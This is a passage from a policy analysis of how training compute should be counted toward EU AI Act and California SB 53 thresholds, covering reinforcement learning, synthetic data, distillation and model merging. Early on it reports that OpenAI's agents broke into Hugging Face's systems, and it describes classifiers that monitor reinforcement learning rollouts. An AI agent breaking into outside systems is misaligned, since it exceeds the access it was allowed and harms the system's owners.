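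None of the leading American developers has published how its training compute is split between stages. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model was built on its largest-ever training run, with more than 100,000 GPUs (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). That statement doesn't include the number of operations or each stage's share. The public estimates therefore range from under a tenth of a model's FLOP to more than half, and a regulator cannot assume any one of them is typical.

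### Reinforcement learning as a run of its own

Developers now plan their largest reinforcement learning runs as separate projects. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its "largest planned frontier RL run" was still on hold. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had held back larger runs for future versions of Astra until it had stricter safety and security requirements in place, and that it had restarted the large run on 28 August.

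The run had its own size, conditions and start date, so in ordinary speech it was a separate training run from whatever produced its starting parameters. The Commission's guidelines and SB 53 would still add its compute to the total for the model it continues, whereas a count of pre-training alone would leave it out.

A run this large can also take a model past a threshold by itself. If generation counts, the example model passes 10^26 FLOP about 81% of the way through its reinforcement learning. A developer that suspended the run halfway would have a model at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, but it could hardly claim that it had never started to train a frontier model, because the planned run would have brought the total to 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP.

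Another question is whether to count the compute used to monitor training. OpenAI's August post says the company now monitors reinforcement learning that involves tools, using classifiers that inspect every token and larger automated systems that investigate anything suspicious. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. For the example model's generation, that would be 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

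The Commission lets providers leave out purely diagnostic work, and monitoring that only raises an alarm seems to qualify. If the developer also lowers the score of every rollout that the monitor flags, the monitor is acting as a reward model and its output helps train the model, so the compute used to run it should count. This is unlikely to discourage safety work, because few developers would weaken their monitoring to remove 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under 3% of the total.

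### Training after release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large run, so it was probably training the next version while the first customers were getting the current one. Recital 111 of the AI Act refers to activities "prior to deployment", a phrase that suits a model in continuous development much less well than a product that its maker finishes and then sells.

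If the compute count ended at a model's first release, a developer just below the EU threshold would have a reason to release an early version before starting reinforcement learning.

The Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle prevents this, and the recital's wording is compatible with that view. The Act's defined term for a first release is "placing on the market", so "deployment" in the recital can also refer to the release of an updated version.

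Training after release also blurs the line between serving users and making training data. A developer may collect answers that the released model generated for customers, score them, and train the model on the good ones. The compute for the training update clearly counts, but it is less clear whether the compute for generating the answers does. The answers are private, model-generated text, and a literal reading of the Commission's rule on discarded samples would include every answer the developer selected from. That could be most of the answers the service ever generated, and generating them could take more compute than all the training stages combined.

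A total that included the compute used to answer customers' requests would provide little information about the model, since the developer would have generated those answers anyway. A workable rule would be to count generation only when the developer ran the model to obtain training material. This would be fairly easy to check, because customers' requests leave separate records.

### Counting only pre-training

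Heim and Koessler's case for counting only pre-training rested partly on how little compute post-training used in 2024. That no longer holds for models with a lot of reinforcement learning. A pre-training count puts the example model at 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half of its full total, and Cursor's statement suggests that at least one real model is in a similar position. Including post-training makes no practical difference for models like Llama 3 or Tülu, where it takes 1% or less of the compute. A rule that includes it therefore adds little burden for developers of those models, and it covers models with heavy post-training that a pre-training count would miss.

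Pre-training is also becoming harder to separate from later stages of training. In the experiments of *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, the model can learn from the same text either before reinforcement learning or mixed into it. Either way, training takes 6 × P operations per token. If a rule counted only pre-training, a developer could lower its reported total by moving some of its text into the reinforcement-learning stage.

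The argument that researchers understand the link between compute and ability best for pre-training has held up better. Epoch AI wrote in a 2026 newsletter that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that developers have probably become much more efficient at it since OpenAI's first reasoning models. R1-Zero's results suggest that an operation of reinforcement learning can add far more ability than one of pre-training, though it may add less once the easy gains are gone. No one has measured the relationship well enough to set a conversion rate between the two.

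A small amount of post-training can also change a model's abilities considerably. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the information company Thomson Reuters further trained an open Chinese model, using reinforcement learning among other methods. The final run lasted three weeks, cost under $450,000, and used at most 368 chips. At their full rated speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second each, the chips could have performed at most about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. The model's average score across the team's benchmarks rose from 73.0 to 78.5, slightly above several well-funded competitors, although its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. The company chose the benchmarks itself, and they lean toward legal work.

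That result is a problem for every compute count, because adding 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to the total would not have flagged the improvement either. It is therefore not a reason to leave out post-training. For an initial filter, a total that combines different kinds of operations is more useful than one that omits half of them.

Developers could make the total more informative by breaking it down. Wilhelm and Kao recommend reporting the FLOP for generation, updates and scoring separately, because two runs with the same total can produce very different results. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* recommends a breakdown by stage for environmental reasons. With these figures, a regulator could still apply the threshold to the total and also see whether a model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP got there through pre-training or through reinforcement learning. That information might justify testing the model sooner.

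## Synthetic data and distillation from a teacher model

In reinforcement learning, a model learns mainly from text it has just written. Developers also train models on text written by other models or by earlier versions of the same model (synthetic data), or train a new model, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher (distillation).

Both methods depend on compute used to train and run an existing model. Running it takes about 2 × P operations per token, so this compute grows with the amount of output. Training it usually took much more compute but happened only once, and the same model may also serve paying customers and help train a dozen successors. A rule can count only the compute for running the model, count the compute for training it as well, or count neither.

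### Generating synthetic data

Developers generate text where good human writing is scarce, for example by expanding a basic mathematics problem into full reasoning steps. They usually generate more than they need and keep the best.

Suppose the example model's developer did this for the continuation of pre-training. It had the checkpoint from the end of pre-training write 5 × 10^12 tokens, kept a tenth, and mixed those 5 × 10^11 tokens into the text for the continuation. The model's total already includes the compute for training on them, but not for writing them:

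2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

The total rises from 1.12 × 10^26 to 1.16 × 10^26 FLOP. Counting only the tokens the developer kept would add 4 × 10^23 FLOP, too little to change the rounded total.

#### Rejected text

The European Commission wants the full 4 × 10^24 FLOP counted, because the selected samples would not exist without the rejected ones. With a stricter filter that kept one token in a thousand, the developer would have to generate 5 × 10^14 tokens to keep the same 5 × 10^11, which would take 4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is more than three times the rest of the model's compute, yet counting only the kept tokens would still give 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

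However, the Commission's exclusion for failed experiments also covers data generation, and a rejected sample can look much like a failed experiment. Suppose the developer tries ten recipes (sets of prompts and settings), generates 5 × 10^11 tokens with each, and trains only on the output of the best. It has again used 4 × 10^24 FLOP and kept a tenth of the text, but it could describe the other nine recipes as failed experiments and report only 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

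One way to draw the line is to ask what the developer would have to do to produce data of the same quality again. Once it knows the best recipe, it can run that one alone, so the other nine served only to identify it. If it filters individual samples, it would have to generate the whole batch again, because it can't tell which samples are good until it has them. This fits the Commission's reasoning about rejected samples, although the guidelines don't put it this way.

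#### Text that anyone can download

The total excludes compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because the Commission accepts that such data may be indistinguishable from other public text. A developer that collects web pages can't tell which of them a chatbot wrote or how much compute the chatbot used.

The exemption makes less sense when the developer generated the data itself. The annex doesn't say who must have generated public data or when it must have become public. On a literal reading, the developer could post its 5 × 10^11 selected tokens online the day before training and subtract 4 × 10^24 FLOP from its total. Most companies would rather not give good training data to their competitors, but a company that already publishes its datasets would lose nothing by doing this. Casper and colleagues propose that a developer's own recent open releases should still count. That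 rule would work here too, and the developer should know how much compute it used.

#### Reusable text

Erben and colleagues would leave out the 4 × 10^24 FLOP despite recital 111, because a developer can store the text and use it for entirely different models.

Reusability alone can't settle the matter, though. A pre-trained checkpoint is also reusable, since a developer can store it, sell it and start many models from it, and Erben and colleagues would count its compute toward each of those models. They would do so for a separate reason, which is that the checkpoint's parameters, unlike the synthetic text, end up in the new model. But the checkpoint and the text both carry abilities that someone used compute to produce, and the developer chose which ones.

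Generating synthetic data can also take a significant share of compute. Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-writers estimate that it was about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for phi-4, a small Microsoft model whose developers used the stronger GPT-4o to write much of the training text. They call phi-4 a relatively extreme case. If a model used 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP for training and another 25% of that for generation, the total would be 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold.

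#### Models that sort data or build exercises

Developers also use models to prepare training material in ways other than writing text. A model can score web pages and discard the poor ones. The same post describes how Kimi K2, a Chinese model, learned partly from practice environments that other models had built, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. According to the post, current counting rules don't neatly capture this compute.

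A model with 10^10 parameters that reads 10^14 tokens of web text to choose the example model's training data uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP, half as much as generating the synthetic data. The Commission's paragraph on synthetic data covers only generation, but selecting the data makes the trained model better, so the compute seems to count under the general rule on compute that contributes to capabilities. Erben and colleagues, however, list data preprocessing among the operations to leave out.

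### Whether developers can trace the compute

During the 2025 consultation on the guidelines, industry asked the Commission to drop the requirement to track compute for synthetic data. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that this compute has no direct connection to the data that ends up in the final training mixture. It says that a whole synthetic dataset is unlikely to go into the mixture, and that developers have no technically feasible way to isolate the compute used to generate the part that does.

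Erben and colleagues point out that a developer may generate ten answers and keep one, or generate a hundred and keep the top 1%, so two similar samples can take very different amounts of compute to produce. They conclude that there is no consistent compute figure per sample.

Neither problem matters much if the developer counts the whole batch. The developer needs the size of the generating model and the number of tokens written, and it knows both when it generates the data. It doesn't have to track which samples enter the training mixture, because rejected samples count too. Even if the true figure for the example model were twice the estimate, the total would be about 3% too low, well inside the Commission's 30% margin.

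The objection is stronger when one team generates data for general use and another team later takes a small part of it. Counting the whole batch toward every model that used a page of it would be excessive. The developer could instead allocate compute in proportion to use. A model trained on 10^10 of the 5 × 10^11 kept tokens would get 2% of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 8 × 10^22, which includes its share of the compute spent on rejected text. This works if the team took an arbitrary 2%, but the whole batch should count if it took the best 2%, because that is another round of filtering.

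For old datasets without logs, a developer could estimate the total tokens generated from the surviving tokens and a typical rejection rate, and document the guess. The same submission supports compute as a metric partly because providers will have to track training compute anyway, for example to work out energy consumption. Generating training data also uses electricity, so a developer that keeps energy records will have much of what it needs to report the compute used.

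### How distillation works

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often has around 100,000 entries. Ordinary training uses only the token that came next. If the text reads "She poured the coffee into a mug", the loss depends on the probability the model gave to "mug", and training treats "cup" as just as wrong as "cloud".

In distillation, the teacher reads the same text and assigns its own probabilities, perhaps 0.6 to "cup", 0.3 to "mug", 0.05 to "glass" and almost nothing to "cloud". The student's training then pushes all its probabilities toward the teacher's. The usual loss for one position is:

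loss = −(q₁ log p₁ + q₂ log p₂ + … + q_V log p_V)

Here q is the teacher's probability for a token, p is the student's, and V is the size of the vocabulary. In ordinary training, q is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token, so only one term remains. The teacher also assigns probability to other reasonable tokens, so the student can learn more from each token in the text.

The teacher's parameters don't change. It needs one forward pass per token, while the student needs a forward and a backward pass:

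FLOP per token ≈ 2 × (teacher's parameters) + 6 × (student's parameters)

If the teacher has more than three times as many parameters as the student, running the teacher takes more compute than training the student. The ratio is often much higher, since the goal is usually a small model that takes little compute to run.

Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train the student. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI and its co-authors. They describe distillation as increasingly standard at the leading laboratories. Meta, for instance, trained its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models by distilling them from a larger one called Behemoth.

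### Three totals for one student

Suppose the developer of the example model, now at 1.16 × 10^26 FLOP, uses it as the teacher for a student with 5 × 10^10 parameters. The developer trains the student from random starting values on 2 × 10^13 tokens.

Training the student: 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

Running the teacher: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The student's total is 6 × 10^24 FLOP if only its own training counts, which is below both thresholds. Adding the teacher's forward passes raises it to 2.2 × 10^25, more than twice the EU threshold. Adding the teacher's training as well raises it to 1.38 × 10^26, above California's threshold.

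| Rule or proposal | Total for this student |
|---|---|
| European Commission | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| California SB 53 | 6 × 10^24, or 2.2 × 10^25 if the teacher's passes belong to the student's run |
| Erben and colleagues, if the student learns from probabilities | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Erben and colleagues, if the student learns from text the teacher wrote | 6 × 10^24 |
| Casper and colleagues | 1.38 × 10^26 |
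| Pistillo and Villalobos | Not specified, because they would mainly lower the threshold instead, by up to ten times |
| Whole lineage | At least 1.38 × 10^26 |

The Commission excludes only the training of the teacher, which it calls the "parent model", so running the teacher falls under the general rule. California's definition mentions neither training nor running the teacher. This student stays below 10^26 FLOP unless the teacher's training counts, and the phrase "original training run" can hardly cover a different model's pre-training.

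#### Probabilities and text

Erben and colleagues count the forward passes of a frozen teacher but not the compute used to train it. They classify teacher probabilities as training signals tailored to the student, in contrast to reusable text. This distinction is hard to maintain because the teacher's probabilities for a fixed text don't depend on the student, so any student with the same vocabulary could learn from them. Storing all 100,000 probabilities for each of 2 × 10^13 tokens would take about four million terabytes, but a developer could store only the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each position, which would take little more than a thousand terabytes.

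Generating the 2 × 10^13 tokens with the teacher would take the same 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP as running the teacher over them. The study's rules count this compute in only one of the two cases, so a developer near the EU threshold could choose the method that isn't counted. The study's annex lists the treatment of distillation as one of its open questions. Counting the compute in both cases, as the Commission does for private data, would remove that option.

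Codistillation complicates the count further because a single forward pass can serve both the student and the teacher, which is still in training. Epoch AI and its co-writers note that Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick this way. A provider could call such passes part of the teacher's training and exclude them from the student's total under the Commission's list, which would leave our student at 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The student learns directly from the results of these passes, so including them in both totals would make more sense, just as shared pre-training counts toward every branch.

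### Whether to count the teacher's training

The case for counting the teacher's compute is that the student's abilities come largely from the teacher. For example, DeepSeek reported direct costs of under $6 million for DeepSeek-V3. Casper and colleagues write that the true cost was much higher, because V3 learned heavily by distillation from DeepSeek's R1, whose development costs the company did not report.

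Their remedy is to count all the compute the developer used for the project, including compute used for a teacher. This applies most clearly when the developer built the teacher only to train students. If the teacher is also a product, like the example model, it is less clear that its training belongs to the student's project. If the teacher had ten students, each student's total would include the same 1.16 × 10^26 FLOP. Dividing that compute among the students would avoid the repetition, but the developer could then lower each student's total by training more of them.

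Adding the full amount also overstates the student's capability. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an experiment in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones while using 60% less training compute. If the same reduction applied here, a student trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP would be about as capable as an ordinary model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Even with a tenfold reduction, it would only match an ordinary model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well below 1.38 × 10^26.

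#### Inheriting the teacher's status

Instead of adding up the compute, Pistillo and Villalobos mainly recommend lowering the threshold for distilled models by as much as distillation reduces training compute. They assume a reduction of up to tenfold, and so suggest thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. Alternatively, they suggest that a student model could be subject to the rules whenever its teacher is above the threshold.

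Much of their evidence for the tenfold figure compares students with their teachers. Orca, which learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and MiniMA used a fiftieth of its teacher's. But a student may be weaker than its teacher, so these figures don't show how much compute an equally good model would have needed without a teacher. The 60% saving does show this, and it would justify dividing the thresholds by 2.5, to 4 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Lowering the thresholds would still leave open what to count. Our student, trained with 10^25 FLOP, would be below the lowered American threshold if only its own training counts and above it if the teacher's passes count too.

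Letting the student inherit its teacher's status is simpler, because the regulator needs to know only which model was the teacher and whether it was above the threshold, not how much ability passed to the student. New York's legislators took this approach in the first version of the RAISE Act, before amendments moved the bill toward California's text.

Under the original version, the teacher also had to cost more than $100 million for the student to be covered. Erben and colleagues cite about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, which would put the example model at roughly $81 million. Pistillo and Villalobos use about $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, which would put it at $116 million. The price of the teacher's chips could therefore determine whether the student was covered.

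Inheritance works less well for small students. A model of a few billion parameters, distilled from the example model to summarise emails, would be covered although it could do very little harm. A regulator could require only a short notification for such models and decide about tests afterwards. It also cannot assume that a student is always weaker than its teacher. In kickstarting, a related method from reinforcement learning, the student starts by imitating a teacher and can then overtake it. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an experiment in which the student needed about a tenth of the steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and went on to beat that agent's final score by 42%.

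### One model or two in the Commission's guidelines

The Commission's guidelines discuss teacher and student models in two passages that are hard to reconcile. In paragraph 23, the Commission names distillation among the techniques that led it to define a model broadly, as everything the provider develops downstream of one large pre-training run. Under paragraph 122, the provider may leave the teacher's training compute out of the student's total, which suggests the student is a separate model with its own total.

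The difference matters for smaller students. Suppose the developer distils the example model into a student with 5 × 10^9 parameters, using 10^13 tokens. Training the student takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP and running the teacher takes 8 × 10^24, for a total of 8.3 × 10^24. If the student is a separate model, this total is below the EU threshold. If it is part of the teacher's lifecycle, it is a version of a model with systemic risk, and the provider must include it in its risk assessment.

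Whether a teacher and its student count as one model also matters when the teacher is below the threshold. If the teacher took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the student took 4 × 10^24, their total is 1.3 × 10^25. Treating them as one model would suggest adding the figures, but under paragraph 122 the provider does not have to.

The exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so the drafters apparently foresaw that teacher and student might be the same model and still didn't want the teacher's training in the student's count. On that reading, paragraph 23 determines which duties follow a model through its versions, and paragraph 122 determines how to calculate each version's compute. The small student would fall under the example model's risk assessment but would not push the teacher, at 9 × 10^24, over the threshold. The Commission hasn't confirmed this reading,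 and a provider could argue that a student trained from scratch on 10^13 tokens had its own large pre-training run and so its own lifecycle.

Treating a student model as part of its teacher's lifecycle need not be a heavy burden. According to *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, the third draft of the EU's code of practice, which sets out ways for providers to meet their duties, introduced the concept of "safely derived models". A provider would not have to repeat the code's safety measures for a distilled version if the original had been through the process, the new version scored no higher on leading tests of general ability, and the provider foresaw no new systemic risks. The submission proposed a looser condition that would let the new version score higher in a minority of categories.

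#### Students that start from the teacher's parameters

The exclusion can't apply when the student starts from the teacher's parameters. For example, a developer may remove layers from the teacher and train the smaller model that remains. Under the Commission's rule on starting values, the teacher's 1.16 × 10^26 FLOP then counts toward the student's total. That total is 1.38 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with 2.2 × 10^25 for a student trained from random starting values, even if the two students turn out about equally good.

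This also prevents an absurd result with self-distillation, in which a model learns from an earlier copy of itself. On its own, the exclusion would let a developer distil the example model's checkpoint into that same model and leave out all the earlier training. Because the parameters continue from the checkpoint, the whole training path still counts. When a provider reports a distilled model, the Commission should therefore ask what the student's parameters were before distillation began.

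### Teachers that belong to another company

In the cases so far, one developer owned both models and had the records for both. A developer can also train on the outputs of a model that someone else trained. If the teacher's parameters are freely available, the developer can run the teacher on its own chips and calculate exactly how much compute the forward passes use. It may not know the teacher's total training compute, but it doesn't need to under the Commission's guidelines. Casper and colleagues would also leave that total out, since they exempt free resources from other developers.

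A student trained from random values contains none of the teacher's parameters, so it makes more sense to treat it as a new model than as a modification of the teacher. If distilling another company's model counted as modifying it, the distiller would become a provider only if it used more than a third of the original compute, which is 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP for the example model's 1.16 × 10^26. An outside company that trained our student with 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP would be below that limit and would not become a provider, although any other new model trained with that much compute would need a notification.

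#### Buying answers from a competitor

The hardest case is a competitor's model that the developer can use only through a paid service. The service returns text and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely tokens. The developer knows how many tokens it bought but usually not how large the model is. Erben and colleagues describe UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers built using 17 models, many of which are closed and have undisclosed compute.

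Leaving out the teacher's training is sensible here, because the developer can't find out how much compute it used. But the Commission's rule on private synthetic data doesn't distinguish between text that a developer generated and text that it bought. Suppose a developer trains a student with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and 2 × 10^12 of the training tokens come from a competitor's service. If the competitor's model uses 4 × 10^11 parameters per token, generating them took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the student's total is 7.6 × 10^24. If it uses 2 × 10^12 parameters per token, generating them took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the total is 1.4 × 10^25. Only the second total is above the EU threshold, and the developer can't tell which total is correct.

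Casper and colleagues would let the developer estimate the compute from the price. If the service charged $2 per million tokens, the developer paid $4 million. At $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, that buys about 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.17 × 10^25. Compute gets about 1.35 times cheaper each year, according to a study that Erben and colleagues cite, so the developer should use current prices. The estimate is rough because the price includes the competitor's profit and other costs, and perhaps some of what it spent on training the model.

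A regulator could do better with little extra work. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can request the documentation of general-purpose models on the EU market. If the student's developer reported which model it had used and how many tokens it had bought, the Office could calculate the compute used to generate them without telling either company the other's figures. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* notes that the draft code had providers disclose their training compute to the authorities but not to companies that build on their models, because the figure could be highly sensitive. The proposal would respect that confidentiality, but it would fail if the developer had broken the service's terms by training on its output, since reporting honestly would mean admitting the breach.

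### Counting the whole lineage

The broadest rule would count all the compute in a model's history. It would include the compute used to train the teacher, any model that generated text for the teacher, the models that helped train those, and so on. Developers could not lower the total by dividing the work among teachers, students and data generators.

Such a count has to add up distinct jobs, because adding up models' totals would count some jobs more than once. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, yet Casper and colleagues describe V3 as having learned from R1, presumably from an earlier version. If each model's total included the other's, the sum would never end. The developer can instead list all the jobs in the history and count each one once. For the same reason, our student's lineage includes the example model's pre-training only once, although the example model also wrote some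 of its own training text.

The rule also needs a starting date, with no further accounting required for text written earlier. Much recent web text comes from chatbots, and a developer that uses it can't tell which ones. Without a starting date, a university model trained with 10^22 FLOP could be assigned 10^26 because a chatbot wrote a few of the web pages in its training data. Nearly every new model would then pass every threshold, and the total would no longer help regulators find the most advanced ones. Developers would still have to account for everything written after the starting date, including text that people wrote partly with a chatbot.

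Regulators could get most of the benefit by limiting the lineage to models the developer chose to learn from. A developer knows which teacher it distilled from and which models it ran or paid to write training text, so it could list them in its notification with the number of tokens from each. For the student at 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the list would have one entry, a teacher at 1.16 × 10^26 FLOP. That would give the Commission good reason to look at the student even though the student's own total is below the threshold.

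## Merging separately trained models

A merged model combines the parameters of two or more trained models, unlike a distilled student, which contains none of its teacher's parameters. The training behind the combined models may partly overlap, and the merged model's total compute can differ by a factor of ten depending on how a rule adds up that training.

### How developers combine models

#### Averaging checkpoints of one run

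Late in training, the parameters tend to move back and forth around a good solution without settling on it. Developers therefore often average each parameter across several recent checkpoints, which improves the model's performance on text it has not seen. Averaging three checkpoints of the example model takes three operations per parameter, or 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP in total, which is half the compute needed to train the model on a single token.

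#### Averaging models trained on different data

A developer can also make several copies of one checkpoint, train each on different data, such as code or medicine, and average their weights. Engineers call the resulting model a model soup. According to *MixtureKit* (2025), which presents software for combining models, a soup keeps the strengths of its members and takes no more compute to run than one of them.

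Other methods work with the changes that training made to each copy:

θ = θ₀ + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

Here θ₀ is the shared checkpoint, v is the change in one copy (its parameters minus those of the checkpoint), α is the weight the developer gives that change, and k is the number of copies. If every α is 1/k, the result is the plain average of the copies. Methods such as TIES and DARE first remove part of each change to reduce interference between the copies.

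Averaging two models' parameters depends on a shared starting point. If the models began from different random parameters, the same parameter serves a different purpose in each, so the average is usually useless.

#### Joining experts

The expert blocks of a mixture-of-experts model can also come from separately trained models. The developer places the blocks side by side without averaging them, and a small component called the router picks which experts process each token. In an older method, BTX, the developer averages the remaining parameters and then trains the whole model further on all the data.

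FlexOlmo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, avoids that last step so that organisations can contribute without sharing their data. Each data owner receives the same public model, freezes it, and trains a new expert beside it on private data. This training makes each expert compatible with the public model and, through it, with the other experts.

#### Fusing models for text and images

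A developer can train a language model and an image model separately and merge them before release. It can also train a single model on both kinds of data, or freeze an existing language model and train only the parts that handle images.

### Three ways to count

Suppose the developer of the example model kept the code branch and merges it into the finished model. The developer calculates how the branch's parameters differ from those of the checkpoint it started from, then adds the difference to the finished model's parameters.

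The model stands at 1.16 × 10^26 FLOP. The branch shares the first 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training with it and then used another 6 × 10^24. There are three possible totals:

- The plain sum adds the branch's whole training path of 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 1.70 × 10^26. This counts the shared training twice. If the developer also repeats the 4 × 10^24 FLOP for synthetic data, the total is 1.74 × 10^26.
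- The unique sum counts the shared training once and adds the 6 × 10^24 FLOP that only the branch used, which gives 1.22 × 10^26.
- The largest-member rule takes the parent with the highest total and ignores the other, which leaves 1.16 × 10^26.

All of these are above California's threshold, so the developer's duties don't change. But the plain sum is about 40% higher than the unique sum, which exceeds the 30% error the European Commission allows.

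The Commission asks providers to include the compute used to train any weights they combine, for example by merging or averaging. It doesn't say whether to count the compute for a shared base once or once for each model. Counting it once is the better reading, because the Commission's general rule is to count compute that contributed to the model, and the chips performed those operations only once. If a developer averaged three checkpoints from one run, saved at 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, adding up the three totals would make it report 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly three times what it used.

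Erben and colleagues recommend the unique sum for averaged models. For checkpoints of one run, only the compute added between checkpoints counts, so the total is the same as without averaging. For a soup, the unique sum counts the base model's training compute once and adds the compute used to train each copy further.

For experts joined in a mixture-of-experts model, however, they recommend the largest-member rule.

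#### Ten models of 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues consider ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, joined as experts. They would count the result as 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26, because joining models, like running several together, mostly draws on abilities the models already have.

The EU threshold applies to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a model merged from ten members trained with 10^25 FLOP each falls just outside it under the largest-member rule. Under the Commission's rule on combined weights, the same model is at ten times the threshold, unless the members share a base. If all ten were trained from one checkpoint that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, that compute is counted once and the total is 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

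| Combined model | Plain sum | Unique sum | Largest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example model with its code branch | 1.70 × 10^26 | 1.22 × 10^26 | 1.16 × 10^26 |
| Three checkpoints of one run | 1.05 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Ten experts of 10^25, no shared base | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Ten experts of 10^25, shared base of 8 × 10^24 | 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Jobs A and B, joined as experts | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 |

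Erben and colleagues concede that the largest-member rule could let a developer hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. For example, a developer could train one expert with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and nine more with 8 × 10^24 each. The total would be 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the developer would report only 9 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. They still prefer the rule because it is practical and they know of no evidence that developers do this or that it would save compute. They write that if such evidence appears, regulators may have to add up the compute of all the members.

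Waiting for evidence is a problem because the rule makes it hard to find. A developer that has to report only its largest expert has no reason to mention the others. A regulator that adopted the rule would at least need to ask for a list of the experts and the compute used to train each one.

Erben and colleagues also treat similar cases differently. If a developer fuses a 7 × 10^24 FLOP text model with a separately trained 5 × 10^24 FLOP image model, they add the two, and the total of 1.2 × 10^25 exceeds the EU threshold. If the developer instead joins a code expert and a medical expert trained with the same amounts of compute, they count only the 7 × 10^24. They don't explain why compute for a second kind of data should count but compute for a second subject should not.

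California's SB 53 does not mention merging, and its definition supports two opposing arguments about a developer that merges separate models A and B. The developer could argue that A is the original run, that B trained a different model, and that the merge itself used no compute worth reporting. A regulator could reply that adding B's parameters is a "material modification" of A, so B's compute counts too.

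#### Merging other people's models

A company may merge models that it did not train. Suppose it downloads two open models, each trained from scratch by a different developer with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and merges them. Under the Commission's rule on combined weights, the result has a total of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. But the test for downstream modifiers is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's compute, and this company used almost none. The Commission could close this gap by counting the second model's training compute as part of the modification. The company would then be a provider, because that compute equals the first model's.

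### How much ability merging adds

The case against adding up the compute of two independently trained models is that the total overstates what the merged model can do. Erben and colleagues argue that when a developer combines the models, capabilities do not increase in proportion to the total compute.

Ordinary training also has diminishing returns to compute. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use for fine-tuning, doubling a model's training compute lowers its loss by only about 10%. A merged model should therefore be compared with a single model trained with the same total compute. If the merged model is much weaker, adding up its members' compute overstates its ability, but if the two are about equal, leaving out some members' compute understates it.

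#### Averaged models

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, trained nine specialists from each of seven base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The specialists covered five branches of mathematics, three sciences and computer code. The researchers then built 10,866 merged models from different combinations and measured their loss. On average, the loss followed a simple formula:

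loss ≈ floor + A ÷ (k + b)

Here k is the number of specialists, b is a small correction, and the floor and A depend mainly on the base model. If b is zero, adding a second specialist lowers the loss by A/2, and adding a ninth lowers it by A/72. In the measurements, five specialists gave about 85% of the improvement from nine, and six gave 90%, so the last three accounted for a third of the specialist training but a tenth of the improvement.

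Wang and colleagues also report that merging performed nearly as well as a single fine-tuning run on all the subjects while using negligible chip time. This saving applies only if the specialists already exist, since training all nine probably takes about as much compute as one run on their combined data.

For a regulator, the floor in the formula matters more. Adding specialists can't take the loss below this floor, but using a larger base model lowers it. The specialists in these experiments learned from about 236,000 examples in total, far less data than in pre-training, so the unique sum would be only slightly above the base model's total. The plain sum would be about nine times as high.

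Other experiments find larger losses from merging. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tests merging on a small model that chooses between given options. The best merge not tuned on the test questions kept 64% of four specialists' gains, and a single fine-tuning run on all the data did 56 points better. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports that merging narrow specialists trades gains in one subject for losses in another. Merging a model that reasons at length with one that answers briefly produced a model that did only one of the two. Merging worked much better when each branch had trained on a mixture of the objectives.

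The example model's code branch never went through reinforcement learning, so the merged model may perform worse than either parent, even though its total compute would be higher.

#### Joined experts

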